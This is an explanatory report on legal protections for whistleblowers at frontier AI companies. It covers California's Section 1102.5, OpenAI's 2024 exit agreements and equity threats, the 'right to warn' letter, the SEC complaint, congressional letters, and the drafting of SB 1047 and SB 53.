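# Whistleblower Protections for AI Company Employees in State Frontier AI Laws

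## Why would an AI company's employee need a special law to report a danger?

A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger at the organisation they work for, to someone inside it or to an outside authority. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to retaliate, which means punishing the person for the report, for example by dismissing them, demoting them or cutting their pay. The United States has many such laws. Since 2024, AI safety advocates have asked state legislatures for new ones written for people who work at frontier AI companies, the few firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. California enacted employee protections in September 2025 in its frontier AI law, SB 53, and Connecticut enacted its own in 2026. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, contains none, contrary to a common belief.

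In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue for protecting insiders because the people who helped create a model are often the only ones with the information and expertise to identify its risks. They point to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, which has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 440 whistleblowers since 2012, even though the government already watches those markets closely. But the SEC pays whistleblowers as well as protecting them, so the figure is weak evidence of how many reports protection alone would produce.

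### Four questions for any whistleblower law

Whistleblower laws differ a great deal in their details. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, sorts those details under four headings, which come down to four plain questions:

- Whom does the law protect? Some laws stop at employees. Others take in contractors, unpaid advisers or former staff.
- What may that person report? It may be only a breach of law, or also a danger that breaks no law.
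- To whom may the report go? The usual candidates are the employer, a government body and the public, often through the press.
- What follows if the employer retaliates? Typically the employee can sue, or complain to an agency, for money or for the old job back.

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower statute, matters most for AI staff because most frontier companies have their headquarters in California. It protects employees in any industry who report what they have "reasonable cause to believe" is a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation (*2024 California Code*, 2024). That standard requires facts that would lead a reasonable person to the same belief, and a report that meets it is protected even if it proves wrong. Employees may report to a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over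 them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation, but the section does not list journalists.

An employer that retaliates owes the employee a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. She can also sue for damages, and a court may add her attorney's fees. The section also covers an employee who has reported nothing, if the employer punishes her because it thinks she may report something. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls the statute "quite strong", which seems fair on most points. One weakness is that it leaves out contractors, whom frontier companies often hire for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults).

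### Reporting illegality and reporting danger

The larger weakness is that Section 1102.5 protects only reports of illegal conduct. CSU Dominguez Hills' staff notice, *Whistleblower Protection Act*, also lists unsafe working conditions, but only where they concern employees' safety or health. The section does not protect an employee who reports a danger to the public that breaks no law.

Many of the dangers that worry AI researchers may involve no violation of existing law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, gives the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy. The release may clearly create a risk without breaking any law. The working group suggested that lawmakers consider protecting a broader range of employee reports, perhaps under a "good faith" standard borrowed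 from cybersecurity. A narrower option would be to protect reports of company policy violations. LawAI advises against this because it could weaken the protection and lead companies to act more riskily overall, presumably by giving them a reason to promise less in their policies.

Law often lags behind technology. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, a music-sharing service founded in 1999. At first it was unclear whether its practices were illegal. By the time courts settled the question, successors with slightly different technology had appeared, and lower courts held some of them lawful until the Supreme Court reversed in 2005. An employee who wanted to report one of those services in 2003 could not have known whether she was reporting a violation.

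### What federal law covers

No single federal statute protects whistleblowers across the private sector. Congress has put protections in more than fifty separate laws, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The statutes listed in the Department of Labor's *Employment Law Guide* (2016) each cover a particular industry or subject. For example, they protect airline staff who report breaches of aviation safety rules, nuclear workers who report breaches of nuclear safety rules, and food workers who report breaches of food law. Deadlines for filing a retaliation complaint under these statutes range from 30 to 180 days. The guide lists no statute specific to AI companies.

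The federal laws that come closest to covering AI staff deal with securities fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies, and of some others that report to the SEC, when they report fraud against shareholders. The Dodd-Frank Act protects, and sometimes pays, people who report securities violations to the SEC. To use either law, an employee has to frame a safety concern as a concern about investors. In *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) describe a 2024 complaint in which OpenAI employees argued, in part, that a company misleads its investors when it breaks its public safety commitments. Wilson and colleagues note that, under this theory, employees of a company that made no safety commitments would have nothing to report even if it built dangerous models.

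Other American laws protect reports of danger, so the advocates' request has precedent. LawAI lists several examples, and the federal code on public contracts contains another. New York's Section 740, a general statute like California's, also covers reports of dangers to public health or safety.

| Law | Whose reports it protects | What danger counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal government employees | "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" |
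| Federal Railroad Safety Act | Railway workers | "a hazardous safety or security condition" |
| Illinois whistleblower statute | Employees in Illinois | A "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety |
| Federal contractor statute (Title 41, section 4712) | Employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grantees | "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" |

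AI whistleblower debates usually give too little attention to the federal law protecting contractors' employees. The U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts* allows a contractor's employee to take evidence of a danger to a member of Congress, an inspector general or a responsible manager, among others, and no agreement can waive her rights. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* has a parallel rule for defence contractors. Washington Technology reported that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had won places on a Pentagon contract for AI tools. On a plain reading, some of their staff may therefore already have a right to report danger.

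This right would be hard to rely on. An employee would have to know what contracts her employer holds, and those can change quickly. The law firm Goodwin (2026), for example, described federal agencies phasing out Anthropic's tools on the Trump administration's orders. The statute also excludes work for the intelligence agencies. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a "substantial and specific danger" may be difficult to prove for AI, because experts disagree about the size and timing of the risks. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, are less concerned about the phrase, since courts have applied it for decades without requiring a catastrophe first.

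### Contracts, secrets and shares

Even an employee with a good legal claim has reasons to keep quiet, and AI companies have some unusual ones to offer.

The first reason is that employees may have signed contracts that restrict what they can say. A nondisclosure agreement requires them to keep the company's confidential information secret. A non-disparagement agreement bars them from criticising the company, which can rule out even criticism based on public facts. American courts generally let adults sign away their rights, and although a judge may refuse to enforce such a contract against a genuine whistleblower, few people can predict when. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, that sweeping agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know this. In the securities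 field, an SEC rule makes it an offence to impose a silencing agreement, whether or not it ever silences anyone.

Section 1102.5 is weaker on this point because it bars any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents a protected report but does not mention contracts. LawAI thought the same phrase in an early version of SB 53 probably would not cover a nondisclosure agreement with an individual employee unless the agreement resulted from a wider company policy.

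An employee who wrongfully discloses a trade secret can also face a lawsuit or even prosecution. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has offered immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". A person who reports a lawful danger therefore gets no immunity under that provision. Section 1102.5 also exempts employers' actions against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets.

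Frontier companies pay much of an employee's compensation in shares. Many of these companies are private, so employees cannot sell their shares on a stock exchange and often have to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company organises on terms it controls. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this gives the employer leverage well beyond the power to dismiss, because it can require employees to sign a restrictive agreement in order to keep or sell their shares. Gantt estimates in *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* that one researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024 had about $1.7 million at stake. A law that covers only dismissal and demotion might not cover such a loss, and a court might consider the value of a private company's shares too speculative to award.

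It is hard to measure how much all this worries employees. Wilson and colleagues quote a few answers from an anonymous survey of AI staff. One respondent knew of no government channel and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", which an employee would struggle to prove in court. These are selected quotations in a paper that argues for new legislation, so they show that the fear exists but provide little evidence of how common it is.

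### An evaluator and a pathogen

Suppose an evaluator at a California AI company tests a new model in 2025, before SB 53 took effect. She finds that it gives expert help to someone trying to turn a pathogen into a weapon. She tells her managers, who release the model anyway. She then reports the result to the state attorney general, and the company fires her. LawAI uses nearly the same case to explain the gap in California law.

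Section 1102.5 covers her as an employee, though it would not have covered a freelance tester who found the same thing. The attorney general is a proper recipient for her report and runs a whistleblower hotline. But if no statute or regulation forbade the release, and she did not believe that one did, she has reported a danger but not a violation of the law. Section 1102.5 then gives her no claim, however accurate her test was and however many people the model puts at risk.

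If she had reasonable cause to believe that the company had also lied to investors about the test, she could report the lie, and the section would protect her even if a court later found that the statements were lawful. Her lawyer would therefore look for a violation of law to include in the report. Bullock and Arnold think a prosecutor might well find one after a disaster, since some American criminal laws are very broad. But she has to decide whether to report before any disaster, when nobody can tell her whether a prosecutor would find one.

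She could also sue for wrongful termination in violation of public policy, a claim that judges rather than legislatures created. Wilson and colleagues count 44 states with some version of this claim, but add that courts have required the whistleblower to identify a specific statutory violation, which she cannot do. Gantt is more hopeful that an employee fired for disclosing a serious risk could win. She would find out whether she could win only after losing her job. If she had also handed over test transcripts that contained trade secrets, the company could sue her.

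### The case against a special law

Opponents can fairly reply that existing law already gives employees substantial protection. CalChamber, the state's main business association, describes California's protections as broad in *Whistleblower Protections* and notes that firing someone for reporting a violation would probably be unlawful even without Section 1102.5. But that doesn't help the evaluator if the danger she reports breaks no law. A better argument is that a legislature worried about dangerous releases should forbid them, since Section 1102.5 would then automatically protect reports about them. SB 53 partly works this way, because it creates duties that a company can break. But this approach helps only with dangers that lawmakers have foreseen.

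A special law may also protect employees less in practice than its terms provide. Aviation workers have had such a law for years, yet the Labor Department took nearly four years to investigate a complaint by Boeing whistleblower John Barnett.

The objection about secrets is more serious. LawAI, which favours new legislation, concedes that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by hiring someone with access to them. Public disclosure of a dangerous capability could also help others reproduce it. Wilson and colleagues answer that a finding of substantial risk need not be a trade secret, and that few whistleblowers have ever revealed trade secrets. The evaluator could describe her result without explaining how the company trained the model. Their second point is weaker, because people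 who face a lawsuit for revealing secrets will reveal few. The more convincing answer is to limit who may receive the report. A law can protect disclosures to a government office equipped to handle them but not disclosures to the press, although this would disadvantage employees who distrust the government.

Mistaken reports are harder to prevent through the wording of a law. Any standard based on reasonable belief protects some people who turn out to be wrong, and a false alarm about a model can delay a product, hurt the company's reputation and take up the time of officials who have few technical staff. False alarms are probably a greater risk when employees report danger than when they report illegality, because a court can eventually decide whether a company broke the law, while two competent evaluators may never agree on whether a model was too dangerous to release. A strict threshold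 reduces false alarms but makes it harder for an employee to know whether her concern is serious enough to qualify.

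## What did OpenAI's exit agreements say, and what did the "right to warn" letter ask for?

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, resigned. Their departure drew attention to how little former employees said about the company. Piper (2024) offered an explanation in a Vox article published on 17 May, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. She had seen OpenAI's agreement for departing employees, and its terms went well beyond the confidentiality clauses common in the technology industry.

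### The exit papers

The agreement contained nondisclosure and non-disparagement provisions with no end date. They barred anyone who signed from criticising OpenAI or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. This secrecy probably helps explain why outsiders learned of the terms so late. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told staff that the provision threatening their equity dated from 2019.

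Employees at firms like OpenAI earn equity in the company in stages, and they generally regard the portion they have already earned, or "vested", as theirs. Under OpenAI's exit documents, departing employees could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign the agreement, or if they signed and later broke it. Piper said this equity was likely worth millions of dollars.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement. He had written that he was leaving because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work humans do). He publicly confirmed that refusing had meant giving up what would probably have become a huge sum. The agreement could not stop him from talking about this because he had not signed it.

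Vox published a second report on 22 May, with leaked documents that show how OpenAI pressured departing employees to sign. A separation letter said they had to sign a release of claims (a promise not to sue the company) within 60 days to keep their vested equity. In two cases, the exit papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review them, a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was warned that not signing could affect his equity.

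One departing employee declined to sign the first version of his exit agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new papers, this time threatening to bar him from selling his shares in future tender offers if he did not sign. OpenAI could carry out that threat and still truthfully say it had never taken anyone's shares. The incorporation documents of the company that held staff equity also allowed OpenAI to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion", and to choose who could sell in a tender offer.

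A contract normally requires "consideration", meaning that each side gives the other something. A lawyer might argue that the agreement wasn't binding because OpenAI gave the employee nothing new and only let her keep equity she had already earned. But relying on that argument would have been risky for someone with a week to decide and perhaps millions of dollars at stake.

The documents and OpenAI's later apology show that the silencing terms existed. It is less clear how often OpenAI staff used the harsher tactics, since Vox describes the seven-day deadline in two cases and the tender-offer threat in one.

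### What OpenAI's leaders knew and what they withdrew

After Piper's first report appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. When she asked whether this was a change of policy, as her sources understood it to be, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on X on 18 May. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision on cancelling equity, but said he had not known about it and should have. Kwon told staff that his team had caught the problem about a month earlier.

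Vox's documents make these accounts harder to accept. Kwon had signed the separation letter with the 60-day condition, and Altman had signed the incorporation documents on 10 April 2023. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have been included without Altman's knowledge, and OpenAI did not answer directly. Signatures don't prove that an executive read every clause or knew how other staff were using them. In a 2025 court declaration, part of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, former employee Todor Markov accused Altman of lying to staff about how much he had known, according to Fortune (2025).

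On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in a memo, which CNBC reviewed, that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also promised not to enforce non-disparagement clauses, and a spokesperson said OpenAI would remove them from its standard exit papers. On these terms Kokotajlo should have kept the equity he thought he had given up, though he could not have known that when he refused to sign.

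The release excluded people whose non-disparagement agreement was mutual, meaning the company had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the people released as a "majority" of past employees. It is unclear how many remained bound, and some of them may not have been free to say so.

OpenAI also left its confidentiality terms largely unchanged. After the memo, most former employees could say they thought the company was careless, but nothing in the memo's reported wording allowed them to reveal confidential facts that might support that criticism. On tender offers, a spokesperson told Vox only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that OpenAI did not expect this to change.

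### A right to warn

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter published on 4 June, twelve days after the memo, called on AI companies to accept four principles. Thirteen people signed it, seven by name and six anonymously. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously worked at Anthropic. The four signatories still at OpenAI were all anonymous, so Nanda was the only named signatory working at a frontier company at the time. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

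The signatories argued that AI companies knew things outsiders didn't about what their models could do, how well their safeguards worked and how serious the various risks were. The companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with the public, and they had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments could supervise them effectively, the signatories argued, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold these companies to account. But broad confidentiality agreements allowed employees to raise concerns only with the companies themselves.

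They added that ordinary whistleblower protections "are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The evaluator in the earlier example faced this problem under California's Section 1102.5. The claim is too broad for American law in general, since some statutes do protect reports of danger. But most of the named signatories had worked for a company based in California, so the gap they described did apply to them.

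The four principles ask each company to promise the following:

1. **No ban on criticism.** The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns. It also will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits, which would cover blocked share sales as well as cancelled shares.
2. **An anonymous channel.** Current and former employees will have a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the company's board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
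3. **Open criticism.** Employees may take risk-related concerns to the public as well as to those three recipients, provided they appropriately protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. **Public disclosure as a last resort.** The company will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

All four principles are requests to companies, and a company that accepted them could later drop them. The signatories did not ask for a statute, but California's legislature eventually wrote a version of the anonymous channel into SB 53.

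The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept. The signatories tried to limit it by agreeing that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it first. A company could therefore make public disclosure much less likely by building a good process, which seems a sensible incentive. But the letter does not specify who decides whether the process is adequate or has failed. In practice the employee would often decide, and a researcher who has lost an internal argument may sincerely believe that the process failed.

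The confidential information might also be dangerous itself, and the fourth principle lacks the third's express safeguard for trade secrets. LawAI's concern about laws that protect every disclosure is therefore a fairly strong objection here. But the signatories saw no effective government oversight at the time, so they could hardly direct employees to a competent regulator instead.

The phrase "risk-related" is also very broad. The signatories' list of risks runs from entrenched inequality and misinformation to human extinction. If the phrase covers all of these, the first principle would protect almost any serious criticism of an AI company. That may be a good rule for non-disparagement agreements, which silence opinions. It is harder to defend for the fourth principle, where the same phrase determines which secrets an employee may publish.

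The letter offers little evidence of danger, since its text names no company, model or incident. But it does show that thirteen insiders thought their contracts prevented them from warning the public, and that six of them were unwilling to sign their names.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The next challenge to OpenAI's agreements relied on existing law. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) reported on 13 July that whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the SEC. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, had followed it with a seven-page letter to the agency's chair on 1 July. He wrote on behalf of "one or more" anonymous clients, so the number of whistleblowers is uncertain.

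The complaint relies mainly on the SEC rule against silencing agreements, which covers communication with the agency about possible securities violations (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns*, 2024). *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (Luskin, 2024) describes four faults that Kohn alleged in OpenAI's agreements. Luskin worked for Kohn's law firm, so her article explains the complainants' case but does not independently verify it.

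- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports of securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements confidential, even though the agreements themselves contained securities violations.
- Employees had to give up the financial awards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

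Because the rule concerns the contracts themselves, the complainants did not have to prove that any model was dangerous or that OpenAI had punished anyone. Luskin adds that SEC regulations of this kind also apply to privately held companies, as OpenAI was. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Workers Seek Whistleblower Cover to Expose Emerging Threats* reports that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had taken a related route when she accused that company of misleading investors. But the rule protects only communication with one agency about one subject, so it would not help an employee who wanted to warn the public about a model.

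Kohn asked for fines even if OpenAI had already corrected its documents. The SEC had set a precedent for this in 2015, when it sanctioned KBR, an engineering and construction company, over a confidentiality statement that KBR had agreed to fix. Kohn also wanted companies to tell all past and current employees that the improper agreements were void. OpenAI responded publicly that it had already changed its departure process, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024).

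In *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (2024), Kohn goes further and asks the SEC to investigate any underlying misconduct that employees "may have been intimidated from disclosing", which leaves open whether any occurred.

The SEC does not appear to have announced any finding or penalty in response to the complaint. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence either way, because a regulator can close a matter, or leave it open for years, without telling the public. A later statement from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, in support of his federal AI whistleblower bill, still refers to AI companies' "alleged" use of restrictive agreements. OpenAI has admitted to the non-disparagement terms, but the claim that the agreements broke federal law remains an allegation, since no public ruling has settled it.

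### The senators' letters and OpenAI's replies

In a letter dated 22 July and published by Senator Brian Schatz's office (2024), five senators asked Altman to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. They also asked whether it would remove other provisions that could penalise critics, for example by excluding them from tender offers. OpenAI's supplier code required suppliers to ban retaliation and provide channels for whistleblowers, and the senators asked whether OpenAI did the same.

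Kwon replied on 31 July. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that he repeated that the company would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual. He also described what OpenAI said were its existing protections, some of which Warren and Trahan (2024) quote. In March 2024, before Vox's first report, the company had opened an anonymous "Integrity Line" for concerns that included AI safety. Its employee handbook prohibited retaliation and stated that staff could make disclosures to any government agency. On tender offers, Kwon repeated that OpenAI had never cancelled vested equity and never would, which did not answer the senators' question about selling equity.

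Altman added on 1 August that OpenAI wanted current and former employees to feel comfortable raising concerns. Press Herald (2024) quotes him as saying that the company had voided the provisions that let it cancel vested equity, which it had never done. Nobody is known to have lost vested equity this way, but the threat could still keep people quiet because former employees had no reason to assume that OpenAI was bluffing.

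Set against the four principles, OpenAI's stated position by August 2024 was mixed:

| What the open letter asked for | What OpenAI said it had done |
| --- | --- |
| No ban on risk-related criticism and no interference with vested benefits | Voided non-disparagement terms unless mutual; promised not to cancel vested equity; made no clear promise on tender offers |
| A verifiably anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent organisation | Opened an anonymous line for its personnel |
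| Freedom to raise concerns with the public and others | Told staff that they could report to any government agency |
| No retaliation for public disclosure of confidential information as a last resort | No matching commitment in the replies as reported |

In a letter to Altman on 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked for OpenAI's revised agreements, the number of SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023, and the number of times in that period that employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities. The last figure would have shown whether the alleged consent requirement had affected anyone in practice.

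Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan followed on 8 August, asking OpenAI how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether the company had disciplined anyone who used it. They also asked which document would prevail if the handbook and an employee's contract conflicted. That question matters because a handbook that permits reports to the government is worth much less to an employee whose signed agreement appears to forbid them.

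Warren and Trahan mistakenly attributed to the open letter a statement that its signatories had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". The phrase does not appear in the letter, though it closely resembles Kokotajlo's explanation of his own resignation. The misattribution makes the letter look like a more specific accusation against OpenAI than it was.

### Claims about danger, and the September hearing

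More specific allegations reached Congress that summer. Grassley cited a Washington Post report in which employees said that OpenAI had "squeezed" its safety testing of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. Warren and Trahan described an earlier episode in which Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Microsoft at first denied this, then changed its account after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and journalists pressed the company.

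The India episode is the best example from these months of an insider exposing something a company had denied. But it concerned a missed safety review, and Warren and Trahan do not claim that the test harmed anyone. The GPT-4o allegation is that OpenAI moved too fast. Neither shows that OpenAI had found a particular danger in a model and was using its exit agreements to hide it.

William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the open letter, gave the most detailed account at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 17 September. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) describes long periods when weaknesses in OpenAI's internal security would have let him, or hundreds of other engineers, bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Saunders also testified that OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigorous testing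 and might miss dangerous capabilities in future models.

His claim about security is serious and concrete, and he was in a position to know. But it is one former employee's account of past weaknesses, without technical evidence that an outsider could check. An employee who reported such weaknesses in 2024 could not rely on Section 1102.5, because a company that secures its models poorly may not be violating any statute.

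At the same hearing, Margaret Mitchell, a former research scientist at Google, said that for a potential whistleblower "it's you and you alone" against a rich company whose lawyers are ready to punish the smallest wrong move, according to Bloomberg Tax. Her point would apply even at a company that had never used exit terms like OpenAI's.

Saunders attached the open letter to his testimony. He also made a request that the letter had not, telling Congress that it needed to provide a clear point of contact and legal protections for employees if it wanted insiders to come forward. OpenAI could withdraw its own agreements and open its own reporting line, but it could not give employees a right to sue or a government office to receive warnings about a model.

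## How did employee protections enter California's frontier AI bills?

California's Senate was already considering a bill with protections for AI company employees when OpenAI's exit agreements became public. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, had introduced SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most expensive AI models, on 7 February 2024. It would have required developers to follow a written safety protocol and keep the ability to shut a model down, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. A short section near the end would have protected employees.

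### The section before the OpenAI dispute

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, describes the bill's employee protections as they stood on 20 March. Under that version, a developer could not stop employees from giving information to the attorney general, or retaliate against them for doing so, if they had reasonable cause to believe the information showed the developer breaking the bill's rules. Developers also had to tell employees about these rights.

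SB 1047's employee protection added little to existing law. Section 1102.5 already protects employees who report that a company is violating a state statute, so it would have covered most of the same reports once SB 1047 took effect. Neither provision would have protected an employee who reported a danger that broke no rule.

The 16 April text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) expanded the section on employee protections. It counted corporate officers as employees, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on models' hazardous capabilities. It also required developers to run an internal process for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports at least quarterly with officers and directors who had no conflict of interest.

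The Senate committee's description of the March text mentions neither feature, so Wiener probably added both after the hearing. He told another committee on 23 April that he had amended the bill after an exchange with the Judiciary Committee's chair, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024).

Vox published its first report on the exit agreements on 17 May, and the "right to warn" letter followed on 4 June. By then the bill had included an anonymous reporting channel for at least seven weeks, so legislators did not get the idea from the letter. The bill's channel led only to the company, whereas the letter's signatories also wanted one to regulators and an independent organisation.

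### The widening of summer 2024

The letter reached Sacramento quickly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, opens by quoting the letter's first paragraphs. The committee then presents the bill as a way to strengthen AI companies' weak obligations to share what they know about risks. This argument mainly supports the bill's risk assessments and audits. The analysis contains little about the employee section, but it records Wiener's commitment to expand whistleblower protections by working with the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which was due to hear the bill next.

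The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), passed both houses at the end of August. It goes further than the April text in four ways:

- An employee could report an AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even when her employer had broken no law. The model could be one too small for the rest of the bill to cover.
- She could report to the state Labor Commissioner as well as the attorney general.
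- A developer could not silence her through the terms and conditions of her employment, or try to enforce terms that did so.
- The same prohibitions applied to the developer's contractors and subcontractors, whose staff could also use the developer's anonymous channel.

SB 1047 defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or from models acting with little human oversight; or other harms of similar severity. An evaluator who found that a model could help someone turn a pathogen into a weapon could have reported this to the attorney general under the bill, whether or not releasing the model broke any law.

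The April version let the attorney general publish any complaint if doing so served the public interest, which could have discouraged reports. The final version kept this power but required officials to first remove confidential information and anything likely to endanger the public.

The danger provision most likely entered the bill in one of the four amendments between 20 June and 22 August, because the expansion was still only a promise on 18 June. It is hard to say exactly when. The Assembly committee's June summary mentions only reports of non-compliance, but it is not a reliable guide to the June text because it repeats the Senate committee's April summary almost word for word and omits the anonymous channel that the bill already contained.

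In his statement in the June analysis of SB 1047, Wiener argued for guardrails on powerful models and a public computing cluster, and did not mention employees. William Saunders came closer to arguing for the bill's whistleblower section when he testified to the U.S. Senate on 17 September, while the bill awaited Governor Gavin Newsom's decision. He asked Congress for a government contact and legal protection, and SB 1047 offered both to people at the companies it covered.

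### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 (CalMatters, *SB 1047*, 2024). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), reprints most of his reasoning. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even basic uses of a large system, regardless of whether the setting was high-risk, and he wanted rules based on empirical evidence.

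None of these objections concerns the employee section, but Newsom did not praise it either, so his silence is weak evidence of his view. Still, his main complaint applied less to this section than to the rest of the bill, because an employee of a covered developer could report a dangerous model of any size.

### A bill about computers and whistleblowers

Wiener introduced SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, on 7 January 2025. When the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) heard the bill on 8 April, the bill's subject was "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers". CalCompute was a planned public computing cluster that would give researchers computing power only large companies could afford. The bill's only rules for AI developers at that point were whistleblower protections, which had been one section of SB 1047. It did not yet require companies to publish safety policies or report incidents.

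The March text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applied to developers that had trained a model using at least $100 million worth of computing power. Employees could report to the attorney general, federal authorities or a colleague with authority to investigate. They could report false or misleading statements about how the company managed "critical risk", or the critical risk itself. This meant a foreseeable and material risk that a model would cause more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one of four ways:

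- the creation and release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack
- conduct by a model, with limited human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user

The text also made retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee showed that her report contributed to her punishment, the developer had to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have punished her even without the report. A court could award attorney's fees to an employee who won.

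This chapter evidently borrows from SB 1047. Its definition of "employee" still refers to "covered models" and "critical harm", terms defined in SB 1047 but not in the new bill. The chapter also carries over a more serious problem by defining a contractor as a firm and its responsible managing officer, together with managers whom the Labor Commissioner has found responsible for a wilful violation. That definition suits a law that punishes firms for labour violations, but read literally, it excludes a freelance tester working alone. A court might have read it more broadly, because the same clause plainly tries to protect people who assess AI risks. Even so, the early drafts may have protected individual contractors less than supporters assumed.

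The March text was narrower than the final SB 1047 in other respects. It dropped the Labor Commissioner and replaced the ban on silencing employees through their terms of employment with the weaker wording of Section 1102.5, which does not mention contracts. It also doubled the damage threshold from $500 million to $1 billion. These changes came months before the bargaining that drew most of the criticism.

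### What the working group recommended

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group published its final report in June 2025. It suggested that protections cover more than reports of illegal activity, perhaps under a "good faith" standard. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, reported that the group recommended covering all employees, contractors and third parties because this would bring "stronger accountability benefits".

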